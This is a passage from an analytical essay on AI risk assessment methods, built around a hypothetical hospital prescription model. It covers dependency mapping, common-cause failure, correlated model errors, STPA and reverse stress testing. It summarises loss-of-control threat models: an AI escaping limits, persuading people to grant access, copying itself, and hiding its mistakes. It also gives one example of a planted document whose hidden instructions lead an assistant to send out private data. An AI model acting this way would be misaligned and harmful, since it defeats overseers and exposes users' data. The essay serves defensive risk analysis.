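Their AI examples do not require superintelligence. An AI surveillance system might catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same system could help a dictatorship identify people to repress, or reveal the hidden nuclear weapons a country relies on for deterrence. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could also make the public so distrustful that governments rush into bad regulation and stop cooperating. Governments would then be less able to deal with climate change or engineered germs.

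These examples are in effect short scenarios of two or three steps each, and Liu and colleagues do not estimate how likely or how harmful any of them is. The classes also overlap with the rest of their scheme. "Misaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, is listed among the intended vulnerabilities, and AI is listed again among the forms of exposure. Someone who turned the scheme into a calculation could easily count AI twice.

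By May 2021 few researchers had taken up the approach. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted 24 citations of Liu and colleagues' work, against 1,046 for two papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that helped found the field. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. That definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not see these outcomes as equally bad.

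Their complaint matters for the choice of method because a scenario writer needs an ending, and the writer's values affect which endings count as catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of what humanity should become, and to learn from risk assessment in other fields. They also worry that fear of extinction could justify dangerous emergency measures. This is a good reason to consult disaster researchers, but the vulnerability method also depends on values, because a person who lists weaknesses has to decide what is worth protecting.

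### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. A decisive risk is one of an abrupt, very large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

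The accumulative account relies on three features. Harms begin locally and compound over time. AI is connected to some critical systems but doesn't control all of them. Changes in one part of society affect other parts, which then affect the first. For example, people who distrust their government may ignore its advice in an emergency, which makes the emergency worse and reduces their trust further.

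Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and rights violations. In the story, people can hardly tell fake videos from real ones, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and trading algorithms make markets unstable. Then cyberattacks black out entire continents, markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that attempts to restore order fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

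The perfect storm is itself a scenario. It starts from a particular world and proceeds step by step to a collapse, and each extra detail makes it less probable, as in *AI 2027*. The general hypothesis is closer to the vulnerability method because it leaves the trigger open. For example, a solar storm could cause the blackout with few changes to the rest of the story. But the six trends are predictions too. Many of Kasirzadeh's weaknesses are ones that AI may create later, unlike the existing weaknesses an engineer looks for when inspecting a power grid.

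Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic shows how quickly trouble can spread, but it is weak evidence for an irreversible collapse, since most countries recovered. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less likely than decisive risk, gives no probability for either, and recommends computer simulations to develop the idea. Vredenburgh has since used the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that a simpler model of AI risk leaves out some of the ways the danger could arise.

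### A list with no natural end

A search for weaknesses without a story will find a great many. Liu and colleagues give examples including ageing, greetings that spread disease, reliance on a few staple crops and the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes, and they say the list is not comprehensive. A story at least gives a reason to include one weakness and omit another. Without one, a hospital manager could spend years on an inventory and still not know whether to start with the supplier or the night pharmacist's old login.

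Defenders can answer that a manager with money for three repairs needs a ranking rather than a complete list. The ranking can start with the number of services that depend on each weak point, or with H where somebody can calculate it. Financial supervisors already watch for weaknesses such as heavy borrowing without knowing what will start the next crisis. Scenario writers cannot tell when their list is long enough either.

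The reply works for choosing the next repair, but it is much less help to someone who has to declare a system safe. Liu and colleagues warn that governments may feel secure after dealing with one spectacular hazard while other dangers grow. Governments could feel just as wrongly secure after finishing a list of repairs.

### Hazards that overwhelm every repair

Some hazards are so large that vulnerability hardly matters. Liu and colleagues mention a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable, and accept that people can only deal with such a hazard directly. In *Risky business*, a review of Perrow's *The Next Catastrophe* in Issues in Science and Technology, Lewis Branscomb agreed with Perrow that the best protection against natural and industrial disasters usually reduces the harm from terrorism too, but made an exception for a terrorist nuclear weapon. In the risk formula,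 if an event would destroy everything and no affordable repair could bring the loss below 99%, almost all the possible reduction in risk comes from making the event less likely.

A defender of the vulnerability method can reply that these hazards are rare, and that an AI system differs from an asteroid because people decide what to connect it to. Kasirzadeh recommends keeping any superintelligence away from most infrastructure, so that it could not use every factory and power grid at once. The same AI would then be a smaller hazard because fewer systems would be exposed to it. But this protection lasts only while people can enforce the separation. If an AI could break into the other systems or persuade someone to connect it, the vulnerability method would not be enough, and its builders would have to limit its abilities or decide not to build it.

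### The stronger chess player

Unlike a storm, an intelligent adversary studies the precautions people take against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are among those who compare facing a superintelligence to playing chess against a much stronger player.

In chess, the players' ratings can give a quite exact forecast of defeat, even if nobody knows which opening will be played. Under the standard rating formula, the weaker player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(g/400)), where g is the difference between the two ratings. With a difference of 800 points, this is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. A wrong guess about the opening would not change the forecast much.

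The argument therefore supports doing without a detailed story. A large gap in ability is a structural fact, like a missing fallback, and can justify a prediction by itself. The argument is weakest in how it measures that gap. Chess ratings come from many games played under fixed rules from equal starting positions. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and the AI might start with far fewer resources.

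Yet if the forecast is right, it is also a reason not to rely on a list of repairs. Repairing nine of a system's ten weak points removes 90% of the risk if accidents strike them at random and equally often, but it may remove almost none if an adversary can find and use the tenth. The adversary may also use an eleventh that nobody listed.

The best reply comes from Perrow's argument for smaller targets. A smaller chlorine tank limits the damage whichever route an attacker takes, while a lock blocks only one route. Similarly, if forty groups of hospitals used truly different models, with separate logins and staff, an adversary would have to succeed forty times to harm them all, and people might notice after the second or third attempt.

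How much this helps depends on how strong the adversary is. Criminals with a good AI model have limited time and money, so they may well fail against forty separate targets. A superintelligence might attack all forty at once, or spend years gaining people's trust until they connected everything to it again. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build one. People who expect AI systems to be weaker, or to improve more slowly, have more reason to spend money on the hospitals.

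## How exposure, concentration and missing safeguards are measured

A vulnerability review of the hospitals has four steps. The assessor maps what each service depends on, measures how concentrated those dependencies are, looks for causes that could defeat several safeguards at once, and lists the safeguards that nobody has built. Economists and reliability engineers developed formulas for the second and third steps long before hospitals could buy language models.

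### Mapping what depends on what

The map starts from the services that a hospital cannot stop, such as prescribing, blood tests and operations. For each service, the assessor asks what it needs to work, then what those things need, until reaching something the hospital could do without or provide itself. The prescription check needs the AI model, which needs the supplier's data centre, the hospital network, the login service and the patients' records. The records need a feed of results from the laboratory. Beside each item, the assessor notes how many patients a day depend on it (the exposure), how long a ward could manage without it, and who else could supply it.

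Places where two branches meet deserve the most attention. For example, the model and a pharmacist who checks doses by hand may both rely on the same laboratory feed for a patient's kidney results. If the feed freezes, both will use last week's healthy value and approve the same dangerous dose, so the pharmacist's check is not independent of the model. The assessor can also read the map in the other direction and count how many services would stop if one item failed, which may be more for the login service than for the model.

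### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which they use to study competition between firms. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

With a single supplier, the index is 1. Suppose the health ministry brings in two competitors, and the three suppliers now check 60%, 25% and 15% of prescriptions. The index falls to 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445. The index is also the probability that the same supplier checked two prescriptions picked at random. Dividing 1 by the index gives about 2.2, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index.

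Squaring the shares is useful because it captures how concentration affects the variation in damage from year to year. If each supplier independently has the same probability p of sending out a bad update in a given year, the expected share of prescriptions affected is p, whether the country has one supplier or forty. But the variance of the affected share is p(1 − p) × HHI, so with forty equal suppliers it is one fortieth of what it is with one.

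Splitting the market reduces the average harm only if harm grows faster than the share of patients affected, as with the railway's chlorine tanks. It probably does in hospitals, because neighbouring hospitals can take the urgent cases if one in forty loses its system, but not if all forty lose it.

The index also depends on which part of the map the assessor measures. In the table, the largest and smallest suppliers rent the same underlying model, and all three use one cloud company.

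| Layer | Shares of prescriptions | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.445 |
| Underlying model | 75%, 25% | 0.625 |
| Cloud company | 100% | 1 |

A ministry that measured only the first layer would think it had the protection of more than two suppliers, even though a failure at the cloud company would affect every hospital. A supplier's share can also understate its importance, for example if the smallest supplier, with 15%, serves all the intensive care units.

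### What financial supervisors want to know about AI suppliers

Banks have a similar problem. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests indicators for four properties of outside AI suppliers: criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance. The HHI covers only concentration. In the hospitals, the four properties would be how badly a ward needs the service, how many wards share it, how easily they could switch, and how far the disruption would spread if the service stopped.

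The FSB also recommends watching several layers of the supply chain, partly because some large technology companies sell both the AI models and the computing power to run them. A bank that changes models may therefore still depend on the same company.

Supervisors do not yet have most of the data. Early in 2025 the FSB surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on the use of AI, mostly through surveys, and many asked firms about outside suppliers. But only a few asked how critical the AI applications were, and few collected anything on whether AI was making firms trade in similar ways. Most of the reporting was voluntary. A supervisor may therefore know that forty banks use the same supplier but not which of their operations would stop if it failed. The FSB also found that financial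 firms seemed to make little use of generative AI for critical functions so far.

Concern has grown since then. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption through "shared technology dependencies", Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. That November, researchers at the European Central Bank found that institutions could share a risk even when they used the same AI technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. The AI indicators have no track record, unlike the debt indicators that supervisors have followed through several financial crises.

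### The beta-factor model

Suppose three checks each miss 1 dangerous prescription in 100. If the misses are independent, only 1 in a million gets past all three. Reliability engineers are wary of such figures because of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, as when flooding knocked out the backup power at Fukushima.

The standard correction is the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a cause shared by the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes it to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If each check misses with probability p, the probability that all three miss is approximately

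βp + [(1 − β)p]³

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 1,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. A common cause behind a tenth of the misses therefore makes the three checks together about a thousand times less reliable than they would be if they failed independently. A fourth check would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term. Halving β, perhaps by giving the pharmacist a separate source of kidney results, would halve the risk.

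The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every check in the group, although many real causes would defeat only two of the three. Estimating β is a bigger problem. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from maintenance records, but researchers have only started to measure how often different AI models fail together.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

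Interest in this question grew out of work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied it in hiring, where an algorithm used by every employer might reject the same person everywhere. Buying from different companies helps only if the companies' models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with existing answers from two public leaderboards. The first had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the second had 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong on a question from the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

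Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This could cancel some of the benefit of better models. For example, if a new generation cuts each check's miss rate from 1% to 0.5% but β rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the rate at which all three checks miss rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000.

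The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens, so it is not an estimate of β. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, and people may choose them too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for both problems. They gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, five times each, and compared all 703 pairs of models. Their score counts shared wrong answers among the cases where at least one model is wrong, and subtracts what chance and tempting answers would produce. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

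Tieman and Markou also wanted to predict which pairs of models would fail together without first observing the failures. They collected up to 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran a file-compression program on pairs of responses. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they have a similar structure. The average score for shared errors was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar structure and 0.086, about half, among the least similar. Differences in meaning between the responses predicted almost nothing. A hospital could use such a test to choose a second model, but they did not check whether models chosen this way work better as a group, and even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

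### Voting and second opinions

A hospital with three models also has to decide how to combine their answers. If any one model can stop a prescription, few dangerous doses get through. But three independent models that each wrongly object to 5% of safe prescriptions would together stop about 14% of them, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A majority vote would cut the false alarms to about 0.7%, but even with independent errors it would miss about 3 in 10,000 dangerous prescriptions, compared with 1 in a million when one objection is enough.

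A vote among real models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time. When models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told from the votes which one was right. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar result for programming, where the strongest pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97 and the better model alone reached 0.98.

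*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta-factor model to a vote among three language models. The models read official web pages about nine chemicals and listed each chemical's hazard warnings, repeating the task ten times per chemical. The vote corrected 36 of the 37 errors that individual models made, but it did not clearly beat the best model, which made none. The remaining error occurred when a server fault removed one model from the vote and one of the other two omitted a warning. The vote-counting procedure was itself a weak point, and the researchers' failure model did not include this case. The researchers also assumed values for the model's beta factor, the shared fraction of failures, rather than measuring it, and nine chemicals are too few to support firm conclusions.

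The source of the data may matter more than the choice of model. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) used some faulty data to test two automated reviewers that both had to approve an AI agent's proposed actions. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that both reviewers approved.

| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
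| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the model reduced unsafe approvals by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 41 for changing the data source. When the only fault was an out-of-date shared source, as with the frozen laboratory feed, giving one of two different models an independent source cut unsafe approvals from 81.7% to 7.3%. A hospital that spent its whole budget on a second model would have missed this cheaper and more effective repair. The independent source helped less when every source was faulty, and the two different models still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions.

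*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for a single checker. If the checker would normally catch a fraction q of errors, but a fraction ρ of errors have a cause that also affects the checker, it catches only a fraction q(1 − ρ). For example, a checker that seems to catch 90% of errors catches only 54% if 40% of errors have such a shared cause.

### Listing the missing safeguards

Missing safeguards don't appear on the map, but an assessor can find them by asking, for each important item, what would prevent its failure, detect it, limit the harm and repair the damage. The hospitals have no trial period for updates to the model, no independent check on the doses it gives and no quick way to list the patients who received wrong ones.

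In its *Loss of Control Playbook*, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research offers a more specific set for loss of control over AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) deliberately set aside a system's capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and its propensities (what it tends to do in real use). They agree that a framework built on these would be ideal, but researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, what those capabilities consist of, and how much of each would be dangerous. One disputed question is whether an AI must be able to copy itself. Several moderate capabilities might also be dangerous in combination, which thresholds for single capabilities would not show.

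Stix and colleagues therefore review three things that people outside the system can decide.

The deployment context is both where an AI is used and what job it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army has a different context from one that selects targets, although both are military. In a hospital, an AI that checks prescriptions is more dangerous than one that drafts the canteen menu. The reviewer also looks for failures that could spread to connected systems, whether or not those use AI.

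Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let an AI affect the world, such as internet access or a connection to the appointment system. For each one, the reviewer asks whether the AI needs it for its job and what else the AI could do with it.

Permissions are the actions the AI is authorized to take with those resources, and the reviewer cuts them to the minimum. The hospital model needs access to the appointment system to schedule care, but it doesn't need permission to cancel a blood test without a nurse's approval. If the hospitals had removed that permission, the follow-up tests might have gone ahead after the Sunday update, and somebody might have noticed the overdoses within days. The restriction would work equally well against a software fault and an AI that was hiding its mistakes, but nurses would have to spend time approving each cancellation.

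The method still relies on scenarios to decide which contexts are "high-stakes". Stix and colleagues searched 130 publications and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Two of the 12 were set in critical infrastructure and two, including *AI 2027*, in the military. These settings became two of the three proposed high-stakes contexts. The third is AI research itself, chosen because companies and researchers already give it attention. Hospitals qualify because official lists of critical infrastructure usually include health care. The method could easily miss a context that no writer had thought of and no official list included.

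### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect these restrictions to weaken over time, because more capable AI will be more useful with broad permissions and competitors will grant them. A sufficiently advanced AI may also persuade people to grant more, or find a way around the limits. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger one.

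Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from the state of vulnerability lead to a loss of control sooner or later, because nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never malfunction. Most of what a government needs to know is how soon that is likely to happen, but they give no probability. If the probability is a constant 1% a year, the chance of disaster within fifty years is about 39%, and if it is 0.01% a year, the chance is about 0.5%. Their definition of the state of vulnerability also requires the AI to have "sufficient capabilities", so judging whether society has reached it means answering the question about capabilities that the review was designed to avoid.

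### Asking experts which sectors are most vulnerable

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each of 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. There were three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

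For most risks, the raters considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. Health care received a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, for discrimination, and for overreliance and unsafe use, which includes doctors signing off on a model's recommendations without checking them. Hotels, restaurants, farming and manufacturing received lower ratings.

The experts also rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable groups, and companies that supply computing power and data as among the least vulnerable. Such ratings can't replace the dependency map, because a cloud company may be very safe itself and still be one that every hospital depends on.

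Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability to include exposure, so using their ratings in the risk formula would count exposure twice. The ratings also have no units, and a sector rated 4 is not twice as vulnerable as one rated 2. Some of the experts volunteered, 79% came from Europe or North America, and each rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. The ratings are a reasonable way to decide where to send assessors first, but they are little help in predicting what the assessors will find.

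### Severity, hidden links and safeguards on paper

These measurements would be the same before a one-hour interruption as before nine days of unnoticed overdoses. An HHI of 0.445 indicates how many patients a fault at one supplier can reach, but not how badly it will hurt them. To estimate the harm, the assessor has to specify a trigger, as in a bank's stress test, which means writing at least a short scenario. β can also change with the trigger. An estimate based on everyday mistakes would be too low for an attacker who searches for an input that fools all three models.

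The map includes only the dependencies that somebody knows about or discloses, but the way models behave sometimes reveals others. Kim and colleagues found that two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A ministry could run the same comparison on its suppliers' models before treating the suppliers as separate. The comparison would not detect a shared data centre or login service, because these don't affect the answers until they fail.

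A safeguard may also exist only on paper. The hospital's policy may require a pharmacist to review every warning, while the night pharmacist dismisses 300 of them in a shift. The assessor can test this by planting dangerous prescriptions and counting how many get through, provided that someone removes them before they reach a patient. Such tests need to be large, because if nothing gets through in n attempts, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 3/n. If all of 100 planted prescriptions are caught, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that the three checks together miss fewer than 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to plant about 3,000 and see all of them caught.

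## The case for combining the two

People who favour combining the methods want each to supply what the other lacks. A map of the hospitals' weak points doesn't show how badly patients could suffer, and the story of the Sunday update doesn't show whether next year's trigger will do its damage through the same weak point.

Analysts also have to decide which analysis to do first, because it limits the second. If they begin with the update, they will probably inspect whatever it touches and may never look at the night pharmacist's old login, but if they begin with an inventory of weak points, they may never finish it. One way to avoid both problems is to agree on an outcome to prevent, search for weak points that could lead to it, and then write scenarios to rank those weak points and test repairs. This keeps the list manageable without requiring the analysts to guess the trigger.

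### What five industries do

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares how nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations analyse risk. All five combine two kinds of analysis. Deterministic analysis requires a system to survive a few chosen accidents under pessimistic assumptions, however unlikely those accidents are. In probabilistic analysis, experts list as many accidents as they can and estimate the probability and harm of each, though nuclear specialists dispute how complete such a list can be.

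| Industry | Fixed tests | Estimated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Emergency cooling must protect the core after a major pipe break, even if the worst single safety failure happens at the same time | Analysts estimate the frequency of thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Safety managers rate other hazards by likelihood and severity |
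| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known software flaws by severity, largely setting aside the chance of an attack | Firms simulate their expected losses in money |
| Finance | Regulators test banks against set crises, such as a severe recession | Banks estimate, for example, the loss they would exceed on only 5% of days |
| Submarines | Engineers must show that the hull stays watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding | Researchers estimate the risk from new technology, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries |

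The balance differs between industries. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, with the regulators' tests as a backstop. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, certifies a boat only on verifiable evidence, such as measurements and tests, so it doesn't accept probability estimates.

The comparison with these industries gives only limited support for combining the two methods. In a fixed test, engineers choose the failure in advance, such as a pipe break or an engine failure, so the test is itself a very short scenario. Its pessimistic assumptions do leave a margin that may also cover milder accidents nobody listed. Cybersecurity comes closest to the vulnerability method, because analysts score a flaw before anyone knows who will exploit it, but a severity score doesn't guarantee safety. The comparison also can't show that using both kinds of analysis made these industries safer, because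 it includes no industry that uses only one.

Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to adopt the same mixture. They argue that some harms are so severe that developers should have to prove their probability is zero. This is stricter than SUBSAFE, which aims for "maximum reasonable assurance", and developers can't do it today. Because developers train a model instead of designing it part by part, they can't calculate its behaviour as engineers calculate the temperature of a reactor. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for anyone to settle on a short list of accidents, and it may find ways around a safety rule. Nor can anyone stage a real loss of control to see what happens. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that people can prove are safe.

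For now, fixed tests are easier to apply to a model's surroundings than to the model itself. A health ministry could require every hospital to be able to work for three days without its AI model, and check by switching the model off. Passing would show only that the hospitals can cope with an outage.

### Bow-tie analysis

Three existing techniques fall between the two methods because they start from an unwanted event or a failed state. An analyst could use any of them on the hospital model that approves doses that weak kidneys cannot clear. The simplest is bow-tie analysis, which Koessler and Schuett recommended as a starting point in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) after reviewing ten techniques from other industries.

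The analyst writes one unwanted event in the middle of a page, in this case "the model approves a dangerous dose". The causes go on the left: a faulty update, a criminal with a stolen password, a frozen feed of laboratory results. Between each cause and the event, the analyst writes the safeguards that could prevent the event, such as trying the update in two hospitals first. The consequences go on the right: a nurse gives the dose, the patient keeps receiving it for nine days, and the same thing happens in other hospitals. The safeguards on this side, which limit the damage, include a pharmacist's independent check, a follow-up blood test and a quick way to list the affected patients.

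The left half of the diagram is a set of small scenarios. A safeguard there usually works against one cause, while a safeguard on the right can work against any cause, including one that nobody wrote down. The finished diagram therefore shows how much the hospitals depend on having guessed the right causes, which is a great deal if nine of their ten safeguards are on the left.

Koessler and Schuett's example is an AI model that copies itself during training. One cause is that the model persuades somebody to give it access to more hardware, and one consequence is that nobody can be sure they have found every copy. More recently, *The Perils of Agency* (2026) used the diagram to interview developers of AI agents. Each developer took a risk they had already tried to reduce, put it in the centre, filled in causes, consequences and safeguards, and described the trade-offs each safeguard had involved.

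An interview like this brings out what developers know, but it starts from a risk they have already recognised. Koessler and Schuett warned that bow-tie analysis often records existing knowledge without adding to it, and that it treats each chain of events as separate. In the hospitals, the faulty update on the left of the diagram also cancels the blood test on the right, but a standard bow-tie diagram has no line for that connection.

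### System-theoretic process analysis

Safety engineers developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems in which such connections matter, especially those that contain software. It has more steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as patients dying of overdoses.
2. They describe the dangerous states that could lead to a loss, and turn each one around to make a rule. If the dangerous state is "a patient receives a drug faster than the kidneys clear it", the rule is that this must never happen.
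3. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller receives. The model and the doctor control the dose, and blood tests tell them its effect.
4. For each action a controller can take, they consider how it could be unsafe. The controller may fail to act, act in the wrong circumstances, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or continue too long.
5. They work out what could cause each unsafe action, and add rules to prevent it.

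In the hospitals, the model can cancel a blood test, which is unsafe if the patient has just started a drug that the kidneys have to clear. When the analysts look for a cause, they find that the model uses the same information to decide who needs a test as it used to approve the dose. A sensible new rule is that no system may cancel a test of its own decisions.

The scheduling software in this example has done what its designers intended. More generally, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop operates properly. An inspector who tested each component separately would find nothing wrong.

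AI researchers have begun to use STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published scenario about keeping an AI system under control, and finds that it can identify causes a less structured analysis may miss. This is evidence that STPA can find missing causes in an existing scenario, but weaker evidence that it would have led anyone to the scenario in the first place. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside existing methods or to check their coverage.

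*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The rule is reasonable, but checking it requires knowing what the model can do, which researchers often dispute.

The inventors of STPA say it finds more causes than other techniques. Koessler and Schuett report that others dispute this and think it may find different causes rather than more. That would still be a good reason to combine it with another technique.

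### Reverse stress testing

A reverse stress test starts from a failure, such as a bank's capital falling below the legal minimum, and searches for events that could produce it. Some versions look for the most probable combination of events.

In 2024, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand reported on a reverse stress test in which several banks found that a combination of events was the most likely cause of failure. Most of the banks included a geopolitical event, and unemployment and property prices were the main causes of large credit losses. The European Central Bank has also decided to require a reverse stress test of geopolitical risk, according to Johnson in *Time to review risk response*.

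For the hospitals, suppose the ministry defines failure as 1,000 patients receiving a dangerous dose before anyone notices. If a fault produces five such patients per hospital per day, failure occurs when

5 × (number of hospitals) × (days unnoticed) ≥ 1,000

or, in other words, at 200 hospital-days. With 40 hospitals on the same version of the model, that takes five days. With two hospitals, it takes 100. The ministry can now see that it has to detect faults within five days or limit how many hospitals receive an update at once, and it has learned this without deciding what causes the fault. It needs scenarios for the next step, which is to find the likeliest ways of reaching 200 hospital-days.

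The answer depends heavily on what counts as failure. A ministry that counted only overdoses would learn nothing about cancelled operations. Searching only for the most probable route to failure can also leave the ministry unprepared for the second most probable.

Financial authorities have also begun to test the effects of AI, though they work forward from cause to effect. QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks* describes Bank of England simulations of whether AI trading agents would all buy or sell together and make market swings worse. A reverse test would start from a market collapse and work out how similarly the agents would have to behave to cause it.

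### From an AI system's features to its harms

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts the two methods in a different order. The assessor starts with the features of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and its affordances, such as internet access. The assessor also considers the areas of life where harm could occur. The assessor imagines one feature at a time at its highest plausible level, keeps everything else the same, and looks for harms that become possible. For instance, if the hospital model became much better at explaining its recommendations, pharmacists might stop overruling it.

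The assessor then traces a path from the feature to the harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the library. Later, while answering a routine question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider. The assessor also works backwards from possible harms, which may reveal paths that the forward search missed. Likelihood and severity are rated in broad bands because there would be little evidence to support precise figures.

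Wisakanto and colleagues accept that such a wide search leaves less time for each path. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. That preference is reasonable for a first survey but poorly suited to deciding whether a particular safeguard is strong enough. Their list of specific hazards is only illustrative and assessors have to add their own, so two assessors could follow the same procedure and miss different hazards.

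### Weak safeguards as a separate term

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate what an AI system can do from the weakness of the safeguards around it, which they call W. For an AI that acts against its designers' intentions, they write

risk score = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

where C is capability, A autonomy, X access to the outside world, P persistence, S strategic competence and M the degree of misalignment. They give shorter formulas for misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure, and W appears in all of them.

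The disaster researchers' formula multiplies its terms, but the function f deliberately does not. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI with no direct access to tools can still do harm through people who act on its answers. Someone who entered zero for access and multiplied would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

A separate term for safeguards fits the vulnerability method, since an assessor can examine safeguards before knowing which threats they will face. But Sienicki and Sienicki also insist on asking whether a barrier addresses the specific mechanism of harm, which requires a scenario. Better passwords, for example, help protect the hospitals from a criminal but not from a faulty update. In practice, an assessor would need a different value of W for each pathway, although the formulas use the same letter for all of them. The scores also have no scale or weights, so the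 formulas are useful mainly as a list of things to investigate.

They leave recovery after a catastrophe out of W, and they warn that an analyst who judges prevention and recovery separately could mistake an improvement for a setback. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and humanity would recover from nine in ten such catastrophes. The chance of permanent ruin is then 1%. A new safeguard prevents mostly the milder catastrophes, so the chance of any catastrophe falls to 4%, but humanity would recover from only eight in ten of those that remain. The recovery rate is lower, but the chance of permanent ruin has fallen to 0.8%.

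### Paying for both

Using two methods takes more work than using one. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and a full nuclear analysis can include thousands of scenarios. A hospital that can afford one assessor for a month may end up with two superficial analyses instead of one good one.

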